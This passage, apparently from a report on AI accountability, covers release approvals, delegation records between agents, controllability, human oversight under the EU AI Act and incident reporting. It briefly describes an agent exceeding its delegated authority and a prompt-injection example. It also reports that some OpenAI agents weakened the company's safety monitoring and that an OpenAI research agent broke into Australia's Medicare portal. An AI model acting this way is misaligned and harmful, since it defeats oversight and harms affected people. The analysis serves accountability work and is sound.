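The ombudsman may conclude that the refusal followed the bank's rules and that the cut-off was the problem. The next step is to find out who approved the cut-off and on what evidence. Suppose the bank tested its model on Monday, the head of lending approved it on Tuesday, and an engineer raised the cut-off from 540 to 560 on Wednesday, just before release. Every step is recorded under the same release name. An investigator can trace the whole release and still find that nobody tested or approved the cut-off used to refuse the applicant.

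In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang calls the missing property justifiability, which means that the evidence available at the time supported the release. He proposes four conditions. First, the bank must have released the same file that it tested. Second, the settings, instructions and tools must also be the same. Third, the test results must come from that version and not from an earlier one. Fourth, someone entitled to approve the release must have done so, for the right scope and at the right point relative to the tests. The bank in the example meets only the first condition.

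His survey of platforms' documentation found that 13 of the 20 platforms for building and releasing software record by default who approved a release and when. One of the best, Google's Cloud Build, stores the approver's account, the time, the decision and a comment. Only 8 of the 27 platforms for running models and agents do so. Several of the 27 store who requested a deployment but not who approved it, and one overwrites the name whenever somebody edits the record. The platform in this group with the most complete record starts recording only when a customer turns the feature on, and nobody can recover earlier events. Although its subtitle refers to software engineering by AI agents, the study did not examine code written by agents or measure whether records contain good reasons.

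No platform in the survey checks whether an approval came before or after the test results it supposedly relied on, although many store both times. Azarang also looked at the published records of 15 busy software projects. Five of them required both a passed test and an approval before release, but their public records gave evidence only of the approval.

The figure of 8 out of 27 is uncertain. AI models graded the platforms under Azarang's rules in two separate passes, and on this question the passes agreed for only 16 of the 27. The contrast with release platforms is large enough to be plausible. A likely explanation is that companies that release conventional software have treated approval as a formal step for years, whereas on many agent platforms, deploying the agent is the only step.

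Ojewale and colleagues would store three kinds of decision in the same log as technical events: approvals, waivers that permit exceptions to the usual controls, and attestations, such as a statement that the bank has a licence for its data. Each entry names the person who decided and gives their reason, the versions covered and any conditions. In the credit case, a waiver might read "Release without the fairness test until 1 April, head of lending, test data delayed." An ombudsman could then ask whether the test was ever done.

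The team built a small open-source program that asks for these details and adds them to a hash chain. The program shows that the design works technically, but the team illustrated its use with hypothetical cases, so there is no evidence yet that it helps investigators resolve real complaints. The field for reasons has the same weakness as the loan officer's, because a manager can type "approved" without giving a reason. Azarang likewise notes that checking the order of records doesn't show whether someone considered a decision carefully or treated it as a formality.

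### Who authorised which agent

AI agents make the "actor" field of a log harder to fill in. Suppose Jonas, who handles complaints at the bank, asks an agent to answer the applicant's letter. This agent calls a second agent to fetch her credit file, and the second agent orders a new credit check, which some lenders treat as a bad sign. If both agents use the bank's general password for the credit bureau, the bureau's log shows only that "the bank" ordered the check. Jonas never asked for the check, and the bank may not be able to tell which agent ordered it.

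Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe each handover between agents as a potential gap in accountability. Agents pass on instructions and passwords, they write, but organisations rarely verify these relationships cryptographically or assign responsibility for them. According to figures they cite, software accounts and keys already outnumber people's by more than 80 to 1 in large organisations. Many of these belong to ordinary programs rather than AI agents, so the ratio reflects the scale of the record-keeping problem more than the spread of agents.

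The basic remedy is to give every agent its own identity. SPIFFE, an existing standard, gives each running program a credential that others can verify cryptographically, so an agent cannot simply claim to be another one. With separate identities, the bureau's log would show that the second agent ordered the check, but not on whose behalf it did so.

A record of delegation provides that link. For each handover, it lists who gave the task, who received it, what the recipient may do, when the permission ends, and which earlier permission it depends on. The credit case would have two handovers.

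| Record | From | To | Permission | Expires | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Jonas | Complaints agent | Read the file for application 88213, draft a reply | 17:00 | Jonas's job role |
| D2 | Complaints agent | File agent | Read the credit file for application 88213 | 15:00 | D1 |

Anyone investigating the credit check can follow the records back from the file agent to Jonas. Neither record permits ordering a new check, so the file agent exceeded its authority, and the investigator can ask why the bank's software did not block it. If D2 had included that permission, the complaints agent would be at fault for granting a permission that Jonas never gave it. A program can enforce the rule that no agent may pass on more authority than it has. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model of this kind, ARIA, which stores every delegation between agents as a separate, cryptographically verifiable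 relationship.

Existing agent protocols do not supply such records. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how others must identify themselves to it. Other agents can use the card to decide whether to give that agent a task, but the card doesn't show who authorised a particular task. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that delegation under this protocol still lacks a verifiable structure for accountability. In 2026, a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, began a project on the identity and authorisation of agents, which may lead to official standards.

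Even a complete chain of permissions leaves two problems. An agent can combine steps that are each allowed into a result that nobody approved, for example by reading a customer's medical bills for one task and using them in a lending recommendation for another. An agent may also follow instructions hidden in a document. If the applicant's letter contained a line telling the agent to mark her complaint as resolved, the log would show an authorised agent performing a permitted action. To find the cause, an investigator would need the text the agent read as well as the record of who gave it the task.

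## Keeping a system under human control

Even after an investigator works out why a bank's model refused one applicant, the model may still be refusing other people for the same reason. To stop it, someone must notice the fault and have the authority and technical means to intervene. ISO/IEC's specification on controllability describes how to build those technical means into a system.

### What the specification asks for

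Under the specification, people can control an AI system if it shows its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. A state is a stage of operation, such as "scoring applications", "paused" or "running last quarter's model". ISO/IEC recommends that each state make sense in business terms, last long enough for tests, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar means, and be reachable through defined operations.

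ISO/IEC acknowledges that nobody can list every state of a deep-learning system in advance, because nobody can fully determine its possible outputs. A credit model's status display might show that it is scoring applications as usual while it refuses everyone who left the income box empty. To see this, the bank would have to display refusal rates for different kinds of applicant as well as whether the program is running.

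The controller, which need not be human, acts through control points, such as a switch or a software function. ISO/IEC calls the control points that serve a particular purpose the "span of control". A loan officer might be able to change individual decisions, while the head of lending can also suspend the model.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over. This can go wrong if nobody confirms the handover. Suppose a bank's monitoring program detects a fault at six in the evening, stops its own corrections and emails the head of lending, who has gone home. Nobody is in control until she reads the email. ISO/IEC says a transfer should ideally happen within "reasonable" limits of time, space, energy and complexity. A team can't test for "reasonable", so the bank would need to set its own limit, such as requiring a named manager to take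 over within 15 minutes at any hour.

ISO/IEC also separates safe states from correct operation. In its example, an AI system wrongly predicts that a loan applicant will not repay, and so blocks the approval. ISO/IEC says the system has failed to operate as specified but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. That may be true for the bank, but the applicant has lost a loan she should have had. The specification defines a safe state as one without unwanted consequences, so a bank that follows it has to decide whose consequences count. If the bank considers only its own losses, it could meet the specification with a model that routinely refuses loans to people who would repay them.

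### Limits, approvals, overrides, stops and rollbacks

Limits on permissions prevent an action, so they work even when nobody is watching. The file agent in the complaints example could not have ordered a new credit check if its credit bureau account had been read-only. Somebody has to foresee which actions a task requires, and software outside the agent has to enforce the limit. If the limit is too tight, the agent keeps getting stuck, and staff may widen its permissions and never narrow them again. Permissions are also of little use for a credit model, which only produces a score. The bank would have to limit what follows from the score, for example by letting the model approve loans but sending every refusal to a person.

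Developers can make a system wait for a person's approval before it acts. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose requiring approval for actions that are risky or that the agent has low confidence in, while routine actions go ahead without it. In their illustrative example, an agent drafts an email and pauses, the person who started the task asks for a different event date, and the agent writes a new draft. A language model decides when to ask for approval by reading the agent's activity record and judging whether the agent has finished the draft. If it misjudges, the request may come late or never. A fixed rule would be more reliable for a check this simple, and the framework allows fixed rules too. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether people who approve the agent's emails catch mistakes.

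An override changes a single decision. To make one, the officer needs the authority to disagree with the model and information that the model lacked or misread, such as a letter showing that the applicant has repaid a debt. If the officer overrides the model before the refusal goes out, the applicant loses nothing, but an override a month later may be too late to help. An override leaves the fault in place, so the next applicant with the same problem needs another override.

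Stopping the model protects everyone who has yet to apply, but the bank then needs another way to decide on applications. At five minutes per application, five loan officers working seven hours can handle 420 of the day's 2,000 applications. The backlog would grow by 1,580 a day, so a manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the model on a suspicion. The stop control also has to work when the system is malfunctioning. ISO/IEC describes an "out of control" state, in which a system can no longer receive or execute instructions, perhaps because a communication link has failed or the computer has run out of resources. If the link has failed, a stop button that sends its signal over it won't work either.

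Rolling back to an earlier version is the most useful response to a faulty update because it avoids the backlog. The bank needs a copy of the old model, the matching cut-off and the code that prepared its inputs, and staff should have practised restoring them. Rolling back does not help if the update did not cause the fault. If the bank redesigned its application form and the new form leaves incomes blank, last quarter's model will misread the blanks too. ISO/IEC also warns that some side effects of a change of state are irreversible. For example, restoring the old model does not recall a refusal letter or an agent's email that was already sent.

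ISO/IEC treats the controller as a system external to the AI. Keeping the two separate matters in practice, because in October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring.

### How 1,604 people come to harm

A stop button is the most familiar of these controls, but a faster one would often help very few people. Suppose a fault causes the credit model to wrongly refuse 100 applicants a day, spread evenly over day and night. The bank takes 14 days to notice, two days to decide what to do, and one hour to stop the model.

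| Stage | Time taken | People wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | 14 days | 1,400 |
| Deciding what to do | 2 days | 200 |
| Stopping the model | 1 hour | about 4 |
| Total | 16 days and 1 hour | about 1,604 |

An instant stop would spare only four people from being refused. Letting a manager suspend the model within two hours of the alarm, without waiting for a committee, would spare about 192. Noticing the fault after one day would spare 1,300.

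The bank could notice that quickly. Suppose the model normally refuses about 800 of the 2,000 daily applicants, and rarely more than 850. A count of 900 would stand out on the first day, but an advertising campaign aimed at students might raise refusals just as much without any fault. A fault could also wrongly approve 100 people and wrongly refuse another 100, which would leave the total unchanged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that people who monitor a system need a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. For the bank, separate counts for self-employed people, students and other groups would be a better signal than one total.

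The balance is different for systems that act fast. A trading program or an AI agent can do most of its damage within an hour, so stopping it quickly matters a great deal.

### Sixty-three seconds for each decision

The bank might instead try to catch wrongful refusals by having people check every decision. Suppose five reviewers each spend seven hours a day on this work. If they have 2,000 decisions to check each day, they can spend 63 seconds on each, which is enough to read a score and a summary but not to compare an applicant's stated income with her bank statements.

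Researchers describe a person who approves each decision as "in the loop". Someone "on the loop" watches the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and someone "over the loop" sets its goals and reviews its overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that approving each decision gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. People who watch for exceptions lose vigilance over time, and those who review overall results learn of harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining all three roles, with a person approving individual decisions only where the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable.

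The bank could also choose which decisions to check. On the day of the fault, the model refuses 900 people, so reviewers who checked only refusals would have 140 seconds for each. If they checked only the 200 applications closest to the cut-off, they would have ten and a half minutes for each. One reason to do this is that HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in credit lending, particularly for ambiguous applications. But a model that reads a missing income as zero would score self-employed applicants far below the cut-off, so their refusals would look clear-cut and would not be among the 200 checked.

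A small random sample would cover this gap. One in nine of that day's refusals is wrong, so a random sample of 30 would include at least one wrongful refusal about 97 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)³⁰ ≈ 0.97). One reviewer could examine all 30 in a day at 14 minutes each. The bank would learn about the fault only if the reviewer recognised a wrongful refusal. Most of the wrongful refusals would still go uncorrected.

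### What makes human control meaningful

A reviewer with 63 seconds has formal control, because she can press "reject". Similar doubts about whether formal control is enough arose in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control.

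One condition for human control, called tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. A credit model fails this condition if the bank wants to lend to reliable people but the model rejects them because a form left out their income. The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. Complete records would not satisfy this condition if everyone named in them could truthfully say that they had no idea how the model behaved.

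A well-designed model could meet both conditions without a person approving each decision, and approval by overworked reviewers does not guarantee that a model meets either. The account therefore demands more than a rule that puts a human in the loop, but compliance is harder to check. It also does not settle whose reasons the system should track when they conflict, as they would if the bank wanted fewer defaults and its regulator wanted more lending to poor districts. Meeting both conditions would not necessarily give refused applicants any control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that studies of human oversight concentrate on the professional's judgement and neglect whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision.

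Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can work towards, using automated vehicles and AI-assisted hiring as examples. One is that people should specify the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. The bank, for example, could bar the model from scoring recently bereaved applicants, whose finances are in disorder for reasons that past loans don't reflect. Another is that people and the AI system should have appropriate and compatible representations of each other and of the task. An officer who reads a score of 548 as a judgement of character will misuse it, because the model only estimates the chance of missed payments.

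The third property is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The fourth is that there should be explicit links between the system's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Both help determine who should be held responsible for the 1,604 refusals. A bank can test the third fairly directly by asking whether each person it holds responsible had the time, information and permission to prevent the harm. Compatible representations are harder to test, because the bank would need evidence of what officers believe about the score.

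### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's rule on oversight of high-risk systems, mainly places duties on the provider. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

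As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to do five things. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to decide not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

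For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. Credit scoring has no such rule, so a bank with one reviewer could satisfy Article 14 if the oversight measures suited the risk.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out duties for deployers. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty would be relevant to the two days the bank spent deciding in the illustration above. Under the Act, financial institutions fulfil the duty to monitor the system by complying with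 the governance rules of financial law. Rules that were not written for AI may therefore determine how closely a bank has to watch for wrongful refusals.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the clause on automation bias. It argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that authorities will find a duty to enable awareness hard to enforce. In the bank's case, the vendor could meet the wording of the clause by putting a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but it was the bank that decided to give its reviewers 63 seconds.

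A European standard may make some of this more precise before the duties begin to apply. CEN's draft prEN 18229-3, which went out for public comment in August 2026, has sections on the time available to react, overload, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and testing for automation bias. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. If the section on reaction time stays in the final standard, providers may have to quantify what ISO/IEC calls "reasonable".

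### Whether overseers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people could not do most of what the policies expected of them, and that the policies could cause harm by making faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

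*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the credit case. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of real people and chose which person in each pair to lend to or hire. The "borrowers" had earlier received money in a game and decided how much to return, and the "employees" had added up numbers for five minutes. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

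About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two kinds of AI equally often. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The warning evidently did not prevent the generic AI from influencing people, which is a bad sign for a law that relies on awareness. But the warning was about discrimination, and one about over-reliance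 might work differently.

Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe their participants as averse to algorithms. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, although the researchers had no separate data to test their models on and may have overestimated the models' accuracy. Overseers can therefore ignore most of a system's advice and still absorb its bias. In later interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

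Hiring decisions showed a similar pattern in a University of Washington experiment, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI suggestions and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but their names and memberships suggested their race. The researchers simulated the suggestions to control how biased they were.

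Other experiments directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29 per cent of those off by two. They also rarely changed their own ratings after checking the AI's, even though they often recognised that the AI was wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

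Suppose the bank's reviewers did as well as the experts who rated teaching videos. They would catch 44 of the day's 100 wrongful refusals. They would also object to 190 of the 1,900 correct decisions, so fewer than one in five of their 234 objections would be right. A manager who saw only the number of objections might conclude that the reviewers were being difficult. But if the bank collected the objections in one place, someone might notice on the first day that many of them involved self-employed applicants without a recorded income. Noticing the fault then, instead of after 14 days, would spare far more people than the 44 the reviewers caught themselves.

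Some evidence suggests that professionals show less automation bias in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task, or experts on tasks unlike their normal work. The four without it all gave experts familiar tasks, and where other studies of that kind did find automation bias, the evidence was much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

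The physicians in the 2025 experiment were also experts doing a familiar kind of task, and they still missed most of the errors. They might have missed as many in messages written by a colleague, so the result does not prove automation bias. If the problem is that proofreading is hard, training people to trust AI less would not help much. Whatever the cause, a bank should not count on its reviewers to catch most wrongful refusals unless it has tested them with planted errors, which would be inexpensive.

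### How an overseer absorbs the blame

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure and so shields the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had acted on this misleading information. In ISO/IEC's terms, the plant did not meet the condition that a system show its state to its controller.

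In a more recent case, from 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for inadequate oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

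The driver could brake and steer, and should have been watching, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber chose a design that depended on one person staying alert through hours in which nothing happened. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control a system. If so, much of the responsibility belonged to the people who chose that design.

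Loan officers may be in a worse position than the driver, because the fault is often invisible to them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* observes that a person can remain responsible for the final decision while the system shapes their attention and confidence. The event log may then count against them, because an entry showing that officer 17 confirmed a refusal after four seconds looks like negligence, and sometimes is. To judge it fairly, an ombudsman would also need to know how many files the officer had to finish that day, whether her screen showed that the income was missing, and how her manager treated officers who overrode the model. The bank could record the workload and the screen automatically, but the ombudsman would probably have to ask the officers about the manager.

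## Making developers and operators answer for harm

To hold someone accountable for refusing her a loan, the applicant has to learn that a model was involved, obtain evidence about it, find a body that will hear her complaint, and get a correction or compensation. Most available tools help only with testing a model once somebody has access to it.

Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems, ranging from software to checklists. In August 2022, they found the first 148 in published audits, news articles, government reports and existing lists, and they kept adding tools until September 2023. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit each supports.

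| Stage of an audit | Examples | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering harms | Incident databases, hotlines | 43 |
| Setting standards | Statements of principle, checklists, model cards | 184 |
| Getting access from the developer | Controlled interfaces to a model | 12 |
| Collecting data independently | Web scrapers, data donated by users | 42 |
| Testing performance | Fairness and accuracy software | 116 |
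| Communicating results | Programs that display datasets | 2 |
| Advocacy | Legal search, spaces for organising | 13 |

These counts come from the paper's text. Its summary table gives slightly higher counts for every stage except communication, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance. Both sets add up to more than 390, probably because some tools serve several stages. In both sets, tools for standards and performance outnumber those for discovering harms, communicating results and advocacy combined by about five to one. The search was in English and ended before most of today's AI agents existed, so it provides little information about tools for auditing them.

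### Learning that a model was involved

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive covers this step for most consumer loans. From 20 November 2026, a lender that rejects an application must say if it relied on automated processing. It must also tell the applicant that she can ask for a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

People affected by other kinds of decision often have to find out for themselves. The tools that Ojewale and colleagues found for discovering harms include the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, and Algorithm Tips, which lists systems in the United States that journalists might want to investigate. Incident databases mostly record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports. Several auditors the team interviewed wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their AI systems.

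Such a law would still depend on each organisation to report what it uses. New York City relies on its agencies to report their AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson said the March 2026 report documented a record number of tools. The agencies may have become more thorough or may be using more AI, but the total doesn't show how many tools they left out.

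### Incidents that only the developer can see

Sometimes the victim cannot discover the harm. On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent lacked the safeguards that the company's public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

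| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

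OpenAI told the agency that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". For those 12 weeks, however, the agency did not know about the weakness and so could not repair it, and anyone else who discovered it could have used it.

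Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. If a law had required the company to report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, the agency would have heard by 27 August, only two weeks earlier than it did. If OpenAI had noticed the breach within a day and reported it a day later, the agency would have heard 81 days earlier. A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise a company would have less to report if it looked less carefully. The notice also has to reach the right person. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours.

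Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

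Article 73 would not have covered a research agent running inside OpenAI, even in Europe, unless the agent counted as a high-risk system on the market. It would not cover every wrongful loan refusal either, because it applies only to serious incidents, which means death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The vendor would have to report a credit model that rejected women because they were women. But if the model rejected self-employed people because a form left their income blank, the vendor could argue that this broke no such law, however many people were refused loans. The high-risk rules will not begin to apply to credit models until December 2027, so vendors will not have to report either case before then.

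Australia plans to go further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government intends to create an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. The official review behind the plan recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, including of misaligned behaviour, according to the third recommendation as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has accepted all 18 recommendations but has not published the review's findings. Its legislation is due in 2027, so the reporting deadline and the definition of an incident are still undecided.

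### Getting evidence from the company

Suppose the applicant takes her case to a consumer group, which suspects that the model treats self-employed people unfairly. The group could choose among dozens of programs for measuring unfair treatment, but it would need access to the model or a large sample of its decisions.

Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build audit tools, at 24 organisations including technology companies, government agencies, universities and newsrooms. Access to data was one of the problems they raised most often. An auditor at a civil society organisation said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," and added that companies usually let in people who are willing to say nice things about the technology.

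Companies offer some access through interfaces they control. For-profit companies built nine of the 12 tools of this kind, but only eight of the 42 for collecting data independently. A company can restrict its interface or raise the price, as Reddit and Twitter did after AI developers began scraping their sites. It may also require researchers to explain in advance what they want to test, which gives it a chance to prepare. Interviewees said companies often left out important details, such as how they sampled the data, which version of the model produced it and why they designed the system as they did.

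Auditors who collect their own data avoid this dependence but take on legal risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its political advertising with data donated by users. Auditors in the United States also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law under which breaking a website's terms of service might count as unauthorised access. One journalist said an exemption from this law would help more than the access European law promises researchers.

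The same journalist preferred to work from outside anyway, because a system's outputs are what affect people and inside access "can actually be a trap". That is a good argument for studying advertisements or search results, which an outsider can sample thousands of times, but a much weaker one for loans. The consumer group would have to persuade several hundred accepted and refused applicants to share their files, and sending the bank fake applications could be fraud. Only someone with the legal power to demand the bank's records can audit a credit model properly.

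Audits can be hard even when records exist. One government auditor said that 90 per cent of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant, and the team found no tool designed to help auditors with this. Standards were plentiful but often too vague to apply. Of the 184 standards tools, 75 were statements of principle and 41 were checklists or similar self-assessments, while only six helped affected people take part in setting a standard. Interviewees also complained that many templates covered fairness and little else, and some doubted whether popular testing methods were valid.

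Tools are scarcest for the work that follows when an auditor finds a problem. The two tools for communicating results both display datasets, and Ojewale's team found no public registry of audit reports. The team cites an earlier survey of 152 practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, in which more than 65 per cent said the audited organisation had not committed to fixing problems within a set time. Ojewale's team found its own interviewees partly through professional contacts, and 22 of the 27 interviews were in North America, so the interviews are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often. But the auditors' complaints closely match the tool counts, which makes the overall findings more credible.

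### New York's test of compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144 tried to solve the problem of access by making employers arrange the audits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) puts the penalty for a first violation at $500. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

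The audit's main measurement is an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal bias against older or disabled applicants.

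For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have used one but decided that the law did not apply to it. An outsider cannot distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

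Employers have this discretion because of how the city defined the tools. Under its rules, a tool that produces a score or ranking is covered only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would apply to an employer that bases 41 per cent of its decision on a software score, 40 per cent on an interview and 19 per cent on experience. If the employer changes the first two weights to 40.5 per cent each, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion and the employer needs no audit, though the score affects candidates almost as much as before. An employer whose recruiters use no formal weights can judge for itself that the score is not the main factor, and nobody outside the company sees that judgement unless the city investigates.

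Employers' discretion may also have distorted the results they published. Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits were above 0.8, perhaps because the tools were mostly fair. But an employer that received a bad result could also have stopped using the tool, changed its role or decided that the law didn't cover it, and the public would never have seen the figure. The published audits are therefore a poor sample of the tools in use.

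The city's enforcement did little to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit that called the city department's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases in the same group. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department handled complaints inconsistently and made little effort to look for violations itself.

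Relying on complaints to enforce this law was bound to work badly because candidates are supposed to learn about the tool from the employer's notice. An employer that posts no notice therefore also makes a complaint less likely. The department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, and lawyers are advising employers to expect stricter enforcement. The law's duties have not changed, and employers still decide first whether it covers them. A similar law for lenders would work better if it covered every model that contributes to a credit decision and required banks to register any they consider exempt. The applicant would still learn little about her own refusal from an audit of averages.

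### Outside reviewers at a frontier developer

No law of this kind requires the developers of the most capable models to publish an independent audit of the danger their systems might pose. Some developers choose to invite outside reviewers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports in which it argues, claim by claim, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, has reviewed several of these reports.

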